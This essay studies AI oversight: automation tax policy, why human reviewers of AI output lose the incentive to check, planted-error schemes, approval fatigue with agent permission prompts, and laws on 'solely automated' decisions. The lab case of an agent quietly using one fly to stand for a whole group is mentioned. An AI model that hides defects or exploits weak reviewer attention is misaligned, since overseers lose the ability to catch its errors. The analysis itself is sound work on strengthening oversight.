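Acemoglu and colleagues built a model in which firms give each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. In the model, the tax rates that would make households best off while raising the same revenue were 18.2% on labor and 26.7% on capital, compared with actual rates of 25.5% and 10% in the 2010s. At those optimal rates, the range of automated tasks would shrink by 4.1% and employment would rise by 4%, but the welfare gain would be equivalent to only a 0.38% increase in consumption.

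If Congress left existing rates alone, the best automation tax in the model would be 10.15%. Firms would then automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than that. Employment would rise by 1.14%, while output would fall by only 0.1%, because machines were only slightly cheaper than people at the tasks that people would take back. This tax would correct for the bias in other taxes, whereas the one in *The AI Layoff Trap* charges each firm for the customer spending that other firms lose because of its layoffs.

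The optimal tax rates depend heavily on how strongly savers respond to taxes. Acemoglu and colleagues assumed that if investors kept 1% more of their returns after tax, the supply of capital would eventually grow by 0.65%. In a published comment on their work, the economist Eric Zwick cited estimates of between 6% and 14%. Robert Hall suggested in the same discussion that if the response were unlimited, as some economists assume, the best tax on capital would be around 10%, the actual rate in the 2010s. Acemoglu and colleagues also assumed imperfections in the labor market but none in the capital market. Assuming equal imperfections in both roughly halves the gains from reform.

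Zwick's other objection was that faster write-offs change only the timing of a deduction, so they are worth little when interest rates are low. The Cato Institute's *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* attributes the apparent gap between taxes on labor and capital mostly to accounting timing, and points out that the top federal rate on each is about 40%.

The timing objection is sound for short-lived software, as the $2,100 in the example suggests, but weaker for long-lived assets. The Tax Foundation studied 15 investment projects and found that moving from no immediate write-offs to full ones raised their average annual return by 1.57 percentage points. Projects with a lot of buildings and other long-lived assets gained the most. The payroll tax also doesn't depend on timing, and a clerk earning $60,000 faces a tax rate far below the top one. There is good reason to think that US taxes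 favor automation, but the estimate that this bias increases automation by around 4% is much less certain.

### Factories that added workers

*Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (Curtis, Garrett and colleagues, 2021) used confidential census data to estimate how US manufacturing plants responded to faster tax write-offs, which reduced the cost of capital. Investment, employment and total output rose, though wages and productivity did not. If cheaper machines mainly replaced people, the plants that gained most from the write-offs should have cut jobs. Demand grew most for production workers, who work directly with the machinery, according to another version of the paper.

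Cheaper equipment can lead a firm to replace some workers, but it can also lower the firm's costs enough that it sells more and hires more people. In these factories, the second effect was evidently larger. Lawrence Katz, also commenting on the model, cited a French study in which automation increased employment in industries that faced foreign competition, but not in others.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that every tax break for equipment destroys jobs. They are weaker evidence about AI agents, since a new machine in a factory often needs an operator, while an agent that settles claims may not. Another study that Zwick cited found that even among firms that bought more equipment because of write-offs, skilled employment rose while unskilled employment fell.

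The results are also consistent with the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, which predicts that cutting taxes on capital creates jobs. They object to how much revenue the government loses for each job. They estimate that the cuts between 2000 and the mid-2010s raised employment by about 1%, and that each extra job cost the government about $163,000 in revenue. Spending the same amount on lower labor taxes would have raised employment by 3.6%, at about $46,000 per job.

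### When the AI bill exceeds the budget

Ordinary budgeting can also make automation look cheaper than it is. Suppose a manager compares the clerk's $76,590 with a $70,000 subscription and expects to save $6,590. If a colleague on the same pay then spends a tenth of their time checking the AI's work, that costs $7,659, and the replacement loses money. The manager could easily miss this cost if the colleague works in another department. Nobody seems to have measured how often managers miss it, but the practitioners interviewed by Bosch and colleagues reported that the work of checking AI output was growing quickly.

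Tax deductions can also improve the first year's figures. The Tax Foundation notes that companies using the new write-offs may report unusually low tax payments in the near term. A manager judged on this year's cash flow could find that attractive, even though the deductions will be smaller later.

There is better evidence that companies have underestimated the AI bill itself. Developers often charge by the token, a unit of text averaging about three-quarters of a word, so the bill depends on how much the AI agents read and write. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) relayed a report that Uber's engineers had used up the company's 2026 AI budget by April. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, said that computing cost his team far more than its employees did. Some heavy users elsewhere ran up bills of more than $150,000 a month.

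A bill larger than the payroll doesn't necessarily mean that AI cost more than the labor it saved. Catanzaro's team works on deep learning, which needs a lot of computing whether or not it replaces anyone. Uber's forecast was too low, but that doesn't show how much work the spending replaced.

Some companies also encouraged employees to use more AI without first checking whether it helped. Meta, for example, ran an internal competition that rewarded token use. By July, workplaces were seeing costs rise without a similar rise in productivity and were looking for cheaper AI, according to *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026). Vincent Gusdorf, head of AI analytics at Moody's Ratings, told O'Brien that "it's very easy to create something you don't need with AI."

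In *Our AI agent experience*, Cohen (2026) advises companies not to ration AI, because they can recover from overspending in the next quarter but not from being left behind. That advice is reasonable for token use, which a company can quickly reduce, but less so for a job it has already eliminated. If usage runs 10% over a $70,000 forecast, the AI costs $77,000, slightly more than the clerk, and the company can't quickly get the clerk back.

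### Proposals to rebalance taxes

The most direct remedy is to cut taxes on labor. This would reduce the cost of employing both clerks and reviewers, and nobody would have to define AI. But it would be expensive, because about three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labor (Ramzanali, 2026, *34 Ways to Tax AI*), and the government would already be losing revenue if AI replaced many workers.

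Several members of Congress would tax AI companies instead. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, describes a House bill led by Greg Casar. Large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services, whichever was greater. Those rates would apply while unemployment was 5% or less, and would rise as unemployment rose above that level. The money would pay for jobs in areas such as housing construction and child care.

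If an AI company passed the 3% tax on in full, the $75,000 subscription would cost $77,250, and the employer would keep the clerk. A $70,000 subscription would rise to $72,100, and the employer would still automate. So even this small tax could prevent some of the least productive replacements. But the same rate would apply to a tool that helped the clerk work faster. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, writing for Brookings, argue that governments should distinguish final AI services from productive capital investment. Taxing only final services would protect useful investment, but it might also exempt much of the AI that companies use to replace staff.

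A tax on replacement itself would be better targeted, and Ramzanali's list includes a layoff tax and a surcharge for displaced workers. Katz doubted that tax authorities could tell which investments replace people and which help them. Some of the terms are also hard to define. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asked, "What counts as one robot?" Companies would have a strong incentive to relabel their software. Zwick noted that when Congress introduced faster write-offs for equipment, consultants built a business around reclassifying parts of buildings so they would qualify.

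Other proposals would change the write-offs. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Senators Mark Warner and Ron Wyden want to end immediate write-offs for data centers. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP) suggests changing depreciation rules to make the tax treatment of AI and automation roughly neutral relative to labor. The Tax Foundation also wants neutrality, but opposes the senators' proposals because they would single out data centers and could drive investment overseas.

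These groups mean different things by "neutral". Letting companies deduct both wages and software immediately is neutral under the corporate tax alone, but labor is still at a disadvantage once the payroll tax is included. Slower write-offs for software would help offset that disadvantage, though they might also reduce investment in equipment that makes workers more productive. ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank, made this objection to an earlier MIT proposal, warning that higher taxes on machinery would significantly reduce wage growth.

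Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, ask what lawmakers want an AI tax to achieve. They prefer broader reform of how the United States taxes income from capital. Such a reform could raise money from AI's gains even if lawmakers never agreed on how to define AI. But it would do little to change an employer's choice between a clerk and an AI subscription, because the employer would still owe payroll tax only on the clerk's wages.

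In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, Muresianu opposes special AI taxes and recommends relying more on consumption taxes and improving the tax treatment of worker training. Funding a payroll tax cut with a consumption tax would narrow the gap between what employers pay for workers and for AI, since customers would pay the same tax on a product whether a person or an AI system had made it. Poorer households would bear more of the burden unless the government compensated them, because they spend a larger share of their income.

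## Can a deployer get real checking from the people it keeps?

Cutting payroll tax would make a reviewer's hour cheaper but wouldn't make the reviewer more careful. The review rule treats q, the chance that a reviewer catches an error, as fixed, but q depends on the reviewer's effort, which an employer usually can't see. The employer gets the same "approve" click from a claims handler who studies a file for three minutes as from one who glances at it.

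### Why better AI makes attention more expensive

An employer that can't see how much effort reviewers put in can pay for results instead, for example with a bonus for each claim that turns out to be right. In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described a problem with this that they call the human-AI contracting paradox. When the AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who approves everything is nearly always right too. Careful checking then hardly changes the reviewer's pay, so the employer has to offer more and more money to make it worthwhile as the AI improves.

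Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists some ways firms may respond: limiting or delaying their use of advanced AI, relying on it entirely and accepting occasional failures, or preferring a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. A firm can also keep its reviewers without paying them enough to check carefully, in which case the approval step catches few errors.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version of the result. In their model, the reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1. Effort costs the reviewer c(e) and catches an AI error with probability q(e). The final output is wrong only if the AI errs and the reviewer misses it, so it is right with probability

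1 − p(1 − q(e))

Suppose the employer pays an amount m for each correct output. A little more effort raises the reviewer's expected pay by m × p × q′(e) and costs c′(e), where the primes mark how fast each quantity rises with effort. The reviewer stops where the two are equal. To sustain effort e, the employer must therefore pay

m = c′(e) / (p × q′(e))

The formula for the payment has the error rate p in its denominator, so the payment grows as the AI improves. The final output is right with probability at least q(e), and the model doesn't allow negative pay. Expected pay per case is therefore at least C/p, where C depends on the effort the employer wants and not on the AI. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% raises this minimum tenfold.

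The table uses their simplest case, in which q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, with a target effort of 0.5. That much effort costs the reviewer 0.125 units per case.

| AI error rate | Payment per correct output | Expected pay per case | Floor (C/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 2.50 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 25 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 250 |

At a 1% error rate, a reviewer who never checks the outputs would earn 49.50 per case, and one who does check them would earn 49.75. Nearly all the pay is for outputs that the AI would have got right anyway. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, model a similar effect in finance, where better AI can raise workers' pay because investments succeed more often even when the worker shirks.

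With these numbers, a firm might also prefer a weaker AI. Full effort costs the employer 10 units per case when the AI's error rate is 10% and 100 units when it is 1%. If each uncaught error does 5,000 units of damage, using the better AI with no review costs 50 units per case. The firm's cheapest choice is then the weaker AI with a person who catches all its errors.

### Can a cleverer pay scheme help?

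Random spot checks don't ensure that reviewers really check the AI's work. The AI is usually right on the cases the employer samples, so a reviewer who copies it will usually pass. Paying reviewers for agreeing with one another doesn't ensure it either, since they will also agree if they all copy the AI.

Yin and colleagues show that under any scheme based only on accuracy, expected pay still grows without limit as p falls. As accuracy x approaches 1, each further gain must be worth more to the reviewer, at least a constant divided by 1 − x per unit of accuracy. If the reviewer values each unit of money equally, adding up those gains gives a lower bound on expected pay that grows with log(1/p). Cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% therefore doubles the bound, instead of multiplying it by ten as before.

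The proof requires one pay rule to work at every error rate, but a deployer that knows its error rate can pay less. At a 1% error rate, it could pay about 82 units for each error-free batch of 100 cases. In the simple version of the problem, that sustains the same effort for about 0.50 units per case instead of 49.75. But the deployer must find out about every error, and a reviewer who makes the effort would still miss the payment on about 39% of batches. At a 0.1% error rate, each batch would need to be about 1,000 cases.

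The required wage also depends on the ban on negative pay. If the employer could fine the reviewer 50 units for each wrong output, a wage of 0.375 per case would be enough at a 1% error rate, and it wouldn't rise as the AI improved. But that fine is 133 times the per-case wage, and it would have to grow as errors became rarer. The threat of dismissal works a bit like a large fine if the employer can trace a missed error to the person who approved it.

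### Planting errors and paying for catching them

The remedy that Yin and colleagues propose is to make errors less rare. The employer secretly gives the reviewer some cases in which the AI's output is wrong and the right answer is already known, and pays a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects. If a share s of cases contain planted errors and the bonus is worth v to the reviewer, the reviewer works until

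s × v × q′(e) = c′(e)

The checker's effort no longer depends on the AI's own error rate. In the simple case, effort is s × v. With 5% planted errors (s = 0.05) and a bonus worth 10 units (v = 10), effort is 0.5 whether the AI errs once in ten cases or once in ten thousand. If the bonus is 10 units of money, it costs the employer an average of 0.25 units per case.

Planted errors also tell the employer what q is, which is how Anthropic used them when it tested Claude Code's permission prompts.

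The main practical difficulty is that reviewers may learn to spot the planted cases. Reviewers who can recognize all of them have no reason to check anything else. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's real past mistakes, which look like any other case. That requires a stock of past mistakes, and a very accurate AI produces few new ones. Altering correct outputs is easier at scale, but the alterations may look unnatural. On a numerical task, a small alteration may pass as acceptable and a large one may be obvious.

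A planted error must also never reach a customer. A claims system can hold back a false payout even if the reviewer approves it. Planting an error is harder when an agent sends emails and changes databases as it works, unless the deployer runs the agent on a copy of its own systems.

The model also leaves out false alarms. A reviewer who only has to approve or reject could collect every bonus by rejecting everything, so the employer would also need to penalize wrongful rejections. And many reviewers have fixed salaries that leave no room for a bonus per case.

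Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on simulated reviewers who respond to incentives as the model assumes. In one experiment, the reviewers made only 25% to 75% of the effort the employer expected, and the scheme still outperformed methods that ignore incentives. It is unknown whether claims handlers or loan officers would respond as strongly.

### Do reviewers catch errors?

People also miss errors for reasons that have little to do with pay. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an AI agent on programming tasks. The agent's work was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a silent defect. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, or misread evidence of it.

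Better displays may not be enough to fix this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With the existing log of the agent's steps, they missed small errors that had large effects. A new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster, which lowered r in the review rule, and made them more confident. It had no meaningful effect on their accuracy, so q stayed about the same.

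The largest of these experiments, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited them in the summer of 2023 for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

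About a third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both. It strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who chose alone favored women, but those who used the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

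These professionals often overrode the AI. Even when it rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either AI, and on average they earned no more than the group without one. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The professionals overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences, and not where it was unfair. Such overrides are also a problem for the review rule, which assumes that a reviewer never makes a correct output wrong.

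In follow-up interviews, participants said they lacked feedback on whether their decisions had been right and wanted guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers clear guidelines and data on their performance and biases.

Other studies do find automation bias. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which a misleading AI suggestion cut the share of correct ratings by inexperienced readers of medical scans from 79.7% to 19.8%. By contrast, Alex Moehring and collaborators studied hundreds of professional radiologists and found that they gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgment. The radiologists also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although it often drew on the same information they had seen. According to Wharton's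 *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, the AI alone did better than about three-quarters of the radiologists, yet those who had it performed about the same on average as those who didn't.

So reviewers may trust AI too much or too little, and an employer can't tell in advance which. Telling reviewers to be more skeptical would help in the first case and hurt in the second.

An experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua supports the idea that better AI can make people less careful. He asked 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications by the applicants' mathematical ability. Recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none, according to a book by Ethan Mollick quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024).

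*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) offers a possible explanation that doesn't depend on how employers pay. In its model, workers who overrate the AI put too little effort into each project, and over some range a more capable AI makes the joint result worse. Giving these workers an accurate picture of the AI helps, but it wouldn't remove the contracting paradox, in which reviewers neglect checking because they know the exact error rate.

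### An experiment on pay

In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) tested whether pay changes how people use AI advice. They begin by supposing that a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and working out the answer takes effort worth a penny. A rational person will then accept the AI's answer even if working it out themselves would raise their chance of being right by up to 17 percentage points.

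In one experiment, 180 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they could accept the AI's answer or solve it independently. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer. The other two groups earned 3 pence per correct answer plus a bonus. The second group's bonus was a flat 3 pence for solving an image correctly without accepting the AI's answer. The third group's bonus was 6 pence and was available only where the AI's confidence was low.

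| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy where people beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The flat bonus made people look more independent but slightly reduced their accuracy. Many chose to "solve" an image and then entered the AI's answer to collect the money. The rate of such matches was 45% with the flat bonus and 17% with no bonus, although some must have been honest agreement. A company that counted only how often its reviewers chose to work independently would have judged the flat bonus a success.

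The targeted bonus raised accuracy by more than seven percentage points on the images where human judgment was most useful. Overall accuracy rose by only one point, and participants found the work more demanding and completed fewer images. They were recruited online and looked at pictures for a few minutes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes empirical research on oversight for consisting mostly of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. The exact percentages probably won't carry over to an insurer's office, where reviewers know the work better but also do it all day.

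### How oversight wears down the overseer

Checking all day may be a problem in itself. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that oversight damages the abilities it requires. When an agent keeps asking permission, its user develops "approval fatigue" and stops paying attention to what the prompts request. Each careful check also delays the job the user is trying to get done.

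Agents also produce more material than a person can follow. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced software developers who take shortcuts to cope, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Over months, people who rarely do the work themselves may lose the skill to judge it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that draws on other people's research, and some of its evidence on agents comes from developers' own accounts. But in Anthropic's test with planted commands, testers blocked fewer of them as a session went on, as the paper predicts. A deployer that measures q on a reviewer's first morning will therefore overestimate it for the rest of the week.

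Mitchell and colleagues want deployers to train staff to recognize fatigue, rotate them to protect their attention, and preserve their skills in the underlying work. They want developers to add friction at important moments so that people stop and think. These measures all make review more expensive.

### Can required oversight make things worse?

If reviewers catch few errors, a law that requires them might do harm as well as waste money. Ben Green argues this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He says that people mostly can't perform the oversight such policies expect of them, yet the policies make flawed systems seem acceptable. An agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by pointing to the official who signs off on each decision, and blame that official when something goes wrong. Green wants agencies to show evidence that their proposed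 oversight works before they adopt the system.

The Joint Research Centre's experiment supports the first step, at least for discrimination. The second is harder to test, because nobody can observe which systems agencies would have rejected if they hadn't been able to promise human review. Green's proposed remedy does look more practical now than it did in 2022. A deployer could plant errors for a month and report how many its reviewers caught. (What the law accepts as human review is a separate question.)

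Passi and Singh share the worry about blame in *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026. They call reviewers without real power "moral crumple zones", a term for people who are held responsible for failures that others caused. Their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows how hard reviewing can be. Researchers there asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent's figures were within the accepted tolerance. The team found only when they examined its steps that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average.

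Someone who checked only the output would have approved that result, though the same method could give a badly wrong answer with different flies. But checking every step is slow. In another example, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

Passi and Singh make three recommendations to deployers:

- Secure audit rights. A deployer should make access to logs and independent assessment a condition of adopting an agent, and define in advance what counts as an incident.
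- Give overseers authority and resources. The deployer should specify who can stop an agent, revoke its access or demand that it redo the work, and should treat oversight as part of the job, with its own time, training and staff.
- Organize oversight at several levels. Individual users need clear controls, teams need ways to escalate problems, and the organization needs audits and records.

These would let an overseer act on an error. They do less to make an overseer look for one, because even someone with full authority to stop an agent gains little from checking an output that is almost certainly right. They fit well with planted errors, which give overseers a reason to look.

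### Sending people where the AI is weak

One reply to much of this pessimism is that people shouldn't be checking everything. Bastani and Cachon's work itself suggests this. Wharton concludes that an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others is better for oversight than one that is uniformly reliable, because people then know which tasks to check.

Targeting also eases the incentive problem, because errors are more common in the cases that reach a person. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases, and its confidence scores flag 500 cases that contain 80 of them, an error rate of 16%. In the simple pay model, an effort of 0.5 then costs the employer about 2.90 per reviewed case, compared with 49.75 if people review everything. Reviewers who see only the flagged cases catch 40 errors instead of 50, for about 0.3% of the total pay.

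The bonus that worked in the image experiment was targeted in the same way. Moehring likewise suggests automating decisions when the AI is highly confident and giving people the harder ones, much as Allianz passes uncertain pet claims to an expert.

How well an AI's confidence can guide which work people review depends on whether it predicts the AI's mistakes, and overall accuracy doesn't measure that. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A deployer choosing between them on accuracy alone could pick the one that needs about a third more checking.

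The other 20 errors in the example are in cases where the AI was confident, and no reviewer sees them. They may include the most harmful errors, like the silent defects that programmers missed while feeling confident. A deployer can estimate how many there are only by having people check a random sample of the confident cases. Errors are very rare in that sample, so reviewers have the least reason to pay attention there, and planted errors would be most useful. The deployer would also need a fresh sample whenever the developer updates the model, because the new version may fail in different kinds of cases.

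## When does a person's approval count as a human decision?

A reviewer who approves everything without reading it prevents no harm, but the approval may still change which laws apply. Some laws protect people only against decisions that software makes alone. If software rejects an insurance claim and a clerk then clicks "approve" on the rejection, the insurer can argue that a person made the decision.

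In 2019 the researcher Ben Wagner used the term "quasi-automation" for an otherwise automated process to which an organization adds people who approve the results without examining them. Wagner warned that rules written for purely automated decisions then no longer apply, according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026).

The person who signs may also become one of the "moral crumple zones" that Passi and Singh warned about. Madeleine Clare Elish named the term after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest person. A supervisor who approves 60 automatic warnings in a shift may have to answer for a wrong one, even though they chose neither the data nor the threshold.

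A supervisor's hurried review can do more harm than good if it removes workers' right to a proper one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software wrongly selects 100 workers for dismissal, and a supervisor who glances at each case saves five of them. Without the supervisor, the law would treat the dismissals as automated and let the workers demand a proper review. If 40 workers asked for one, and proper reviews caught 60% of the errors, 24 would keep their jobs. If workers keep that right either way, the hurried review helps a little, because the supervisor will occasionally recognize a name and remember that the worker was in hospital that week.

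### Amazon's warnings and Cigna's denials

In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote to the US National Labor Relations Board that the system at its Baltimore warehouse tracked each worker's productivity rate and generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". When The Verge published the letter in 2019, Amazon denied that it fired people automatically and said that supervisors could override the system. SmarterArticles reports that the warehouse had dismissed roughly 300 full-time workers for inefficiency over about 13 months, out of a full-time staff of about 2,500.

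The letter and the denial can both be true, since supervisors can have the power to override a system and hardly ever use it. The number of overrides would have shown how often they used it, but neither statement included that number.

In 2021 Amazon said it would average "time off task", the minutes when a worker's scanner sat idle, over a longer period. That year California also passed a law requiring warehouse employers to disclose their quotas, and in 2024 the state fined Amazon $5.9 million under that law. Amazon contested the fine. These changes affected the targets and how Amazon measured them, but did not require a supervisor to look into a case before a dismissal.

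In 2023, the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna could sign off on denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna's software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepted for it, and doctors could deny the requests that didn't match. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for routine, inexpensive procedures and denied nobody care because it took place after treatment.

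Policyholders sued Cigna in 2023, and in 2025 a federal judge let part of the case proceed. A California law in force since January 2025 requires a licensed professional to decide whether care is medically necessary and to consider the patient's own clinical history. The requirement to consider the patient's history matters more here, because requiring only a doctor's signature would have changed little at Cigna.

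### "Solely" automated decisions in European law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organization that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

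In guidelines finalized in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would have let an organization avoid the article by having a person sign off on each decision. Human involvement has to be more than a token gesture, and it has to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, who considers all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in a 2023 case against Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that, on the evidence Uber had given, the staff's part was little more than symbolic.

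The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the organization receiving it "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have owed the applicant Article 22's protections, because the only decision would have been the one made by a person at the bank.

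The ruling makes it much harder to escape Article 22 by splitting a decision between two companies. It doesn't establish how strongly a bank must rely on a score for the score itself to count as the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. A bank whose staff read the file and approved a third of low scorers could argue much more convincingly that its staff made the decisions.

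In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR to let a company rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. This would make some fully automated decisions easier to justify. But the proposal kept the word "solely", so it did not settle how much a person must do before a decision no longer counts as solely automated.

### Platform workers

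The Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through digital platforms, such as couriers and ride-hailing drivers. EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to write it into national law. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The people who oversee a platform's software need the competence, training and authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.

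The directive doesn't specify how much that human being has to do, so a platform might try to comply by having someone click to approve each decision. But it also gives workers rights that apply however much the person did. They can ask for an explanation of a decision that software made or only supported. For a suspension or termination, the platform must give written reasons, and if the worker asks for a review, it must reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform has to correct it or, where that isn't possible, pay compensation.

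This design seems better than one that depends on the word "solely", because a platform gains less by adding a person's signature. But a worker still has to make a request, and someone has to examine it properly.

### Colorado presumes that a score mattered

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies even when a person makes the final decision, if an automated output "materially influences" that decision. This means that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The law covers decisions made from January 1, 2027 in areas such as employment, lending and housing.

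An employer could say that its recruiter saw the score but ignored it, and a rejected applicant would struggle to prove otherwise. The state attorney general therefore adopted rules on November 19, 2026 that put the burden of proof on the employer. The main rule, quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), presumes that a tool's score, ranking or recommendation about a person materially influenced a decision if the deployer reviewed it before or during that decision.

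An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. Relevant evidence includes:

- an independent review of substantial information other than the tool's output
- enough time to carry out that review
- the authority and subject expertise to do it
- a decision that went against the output

In the rules' example, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it.

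An October draft presumed that a tool's output had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed the output and the outcome matched it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as an accurate tool would trigger the presumption every time.

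That is true, and the adopted wording that Staney quotes has the same effect. But the burden on a careful employer is modest. The presumption determines only whether the law covers the tool, not whether the employer discriminated against anyone, and a manager who interviewed the candidates should have notes. I worry more about the last item on the list, because an employer that wants evidence of independence could have its recruiters occasionally overrule the tool for show, much as participants in the image experiment "solved" images by entering the AI's answer.

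When the law covers a tool, the employer must explain to a rejected applicant within 30 days what part the tool played in the decision. If the applicant asks for a human review, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, without help from AI. The law requires a trained reviewer who has authority to override the decision, considers the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". But the employer has to provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

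Enforcement looks weak. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and usually has to give the company 60 days to fix the problem first, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. Legislators gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra full-time employee. Staney adds that the rules are not yet final, and that a court order has suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

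The law also exempts organizations covered by the federal health privacy law HIPAA, except in their role as employers. Those organizations include health insurers, so the law apparently would not cover batch denials like Cigna's.

### California requires corroboration

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, takes effect on July 1, 2027 and bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a human reviewer must corroborate its output. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

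Whether approval counts as a human decision depends largely on what the reviewer has to check. An earlier version of the bill, summarized in a California Legislature analysis, required "an independent investigation". The law firm CDF Labor Law (2026) says the version that passed allows the reviewer to use either the data that produced the output or other supporting information. The firm nevertheless expects reviewers to consult personnel files, evaluations, work product and witnesses.

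Suppose a courier's score is low because the app recorded 40 idle minutes a day. A reviewer who opens the app's log will find those 40 minutes and could conclude that they corroborate the score. But this check confirms only that the software added up the minutes correctly, not that the courier did anything wrong. If the reviewer phoned the courier, they might learn that a restaurant on the route is always late with its orders.

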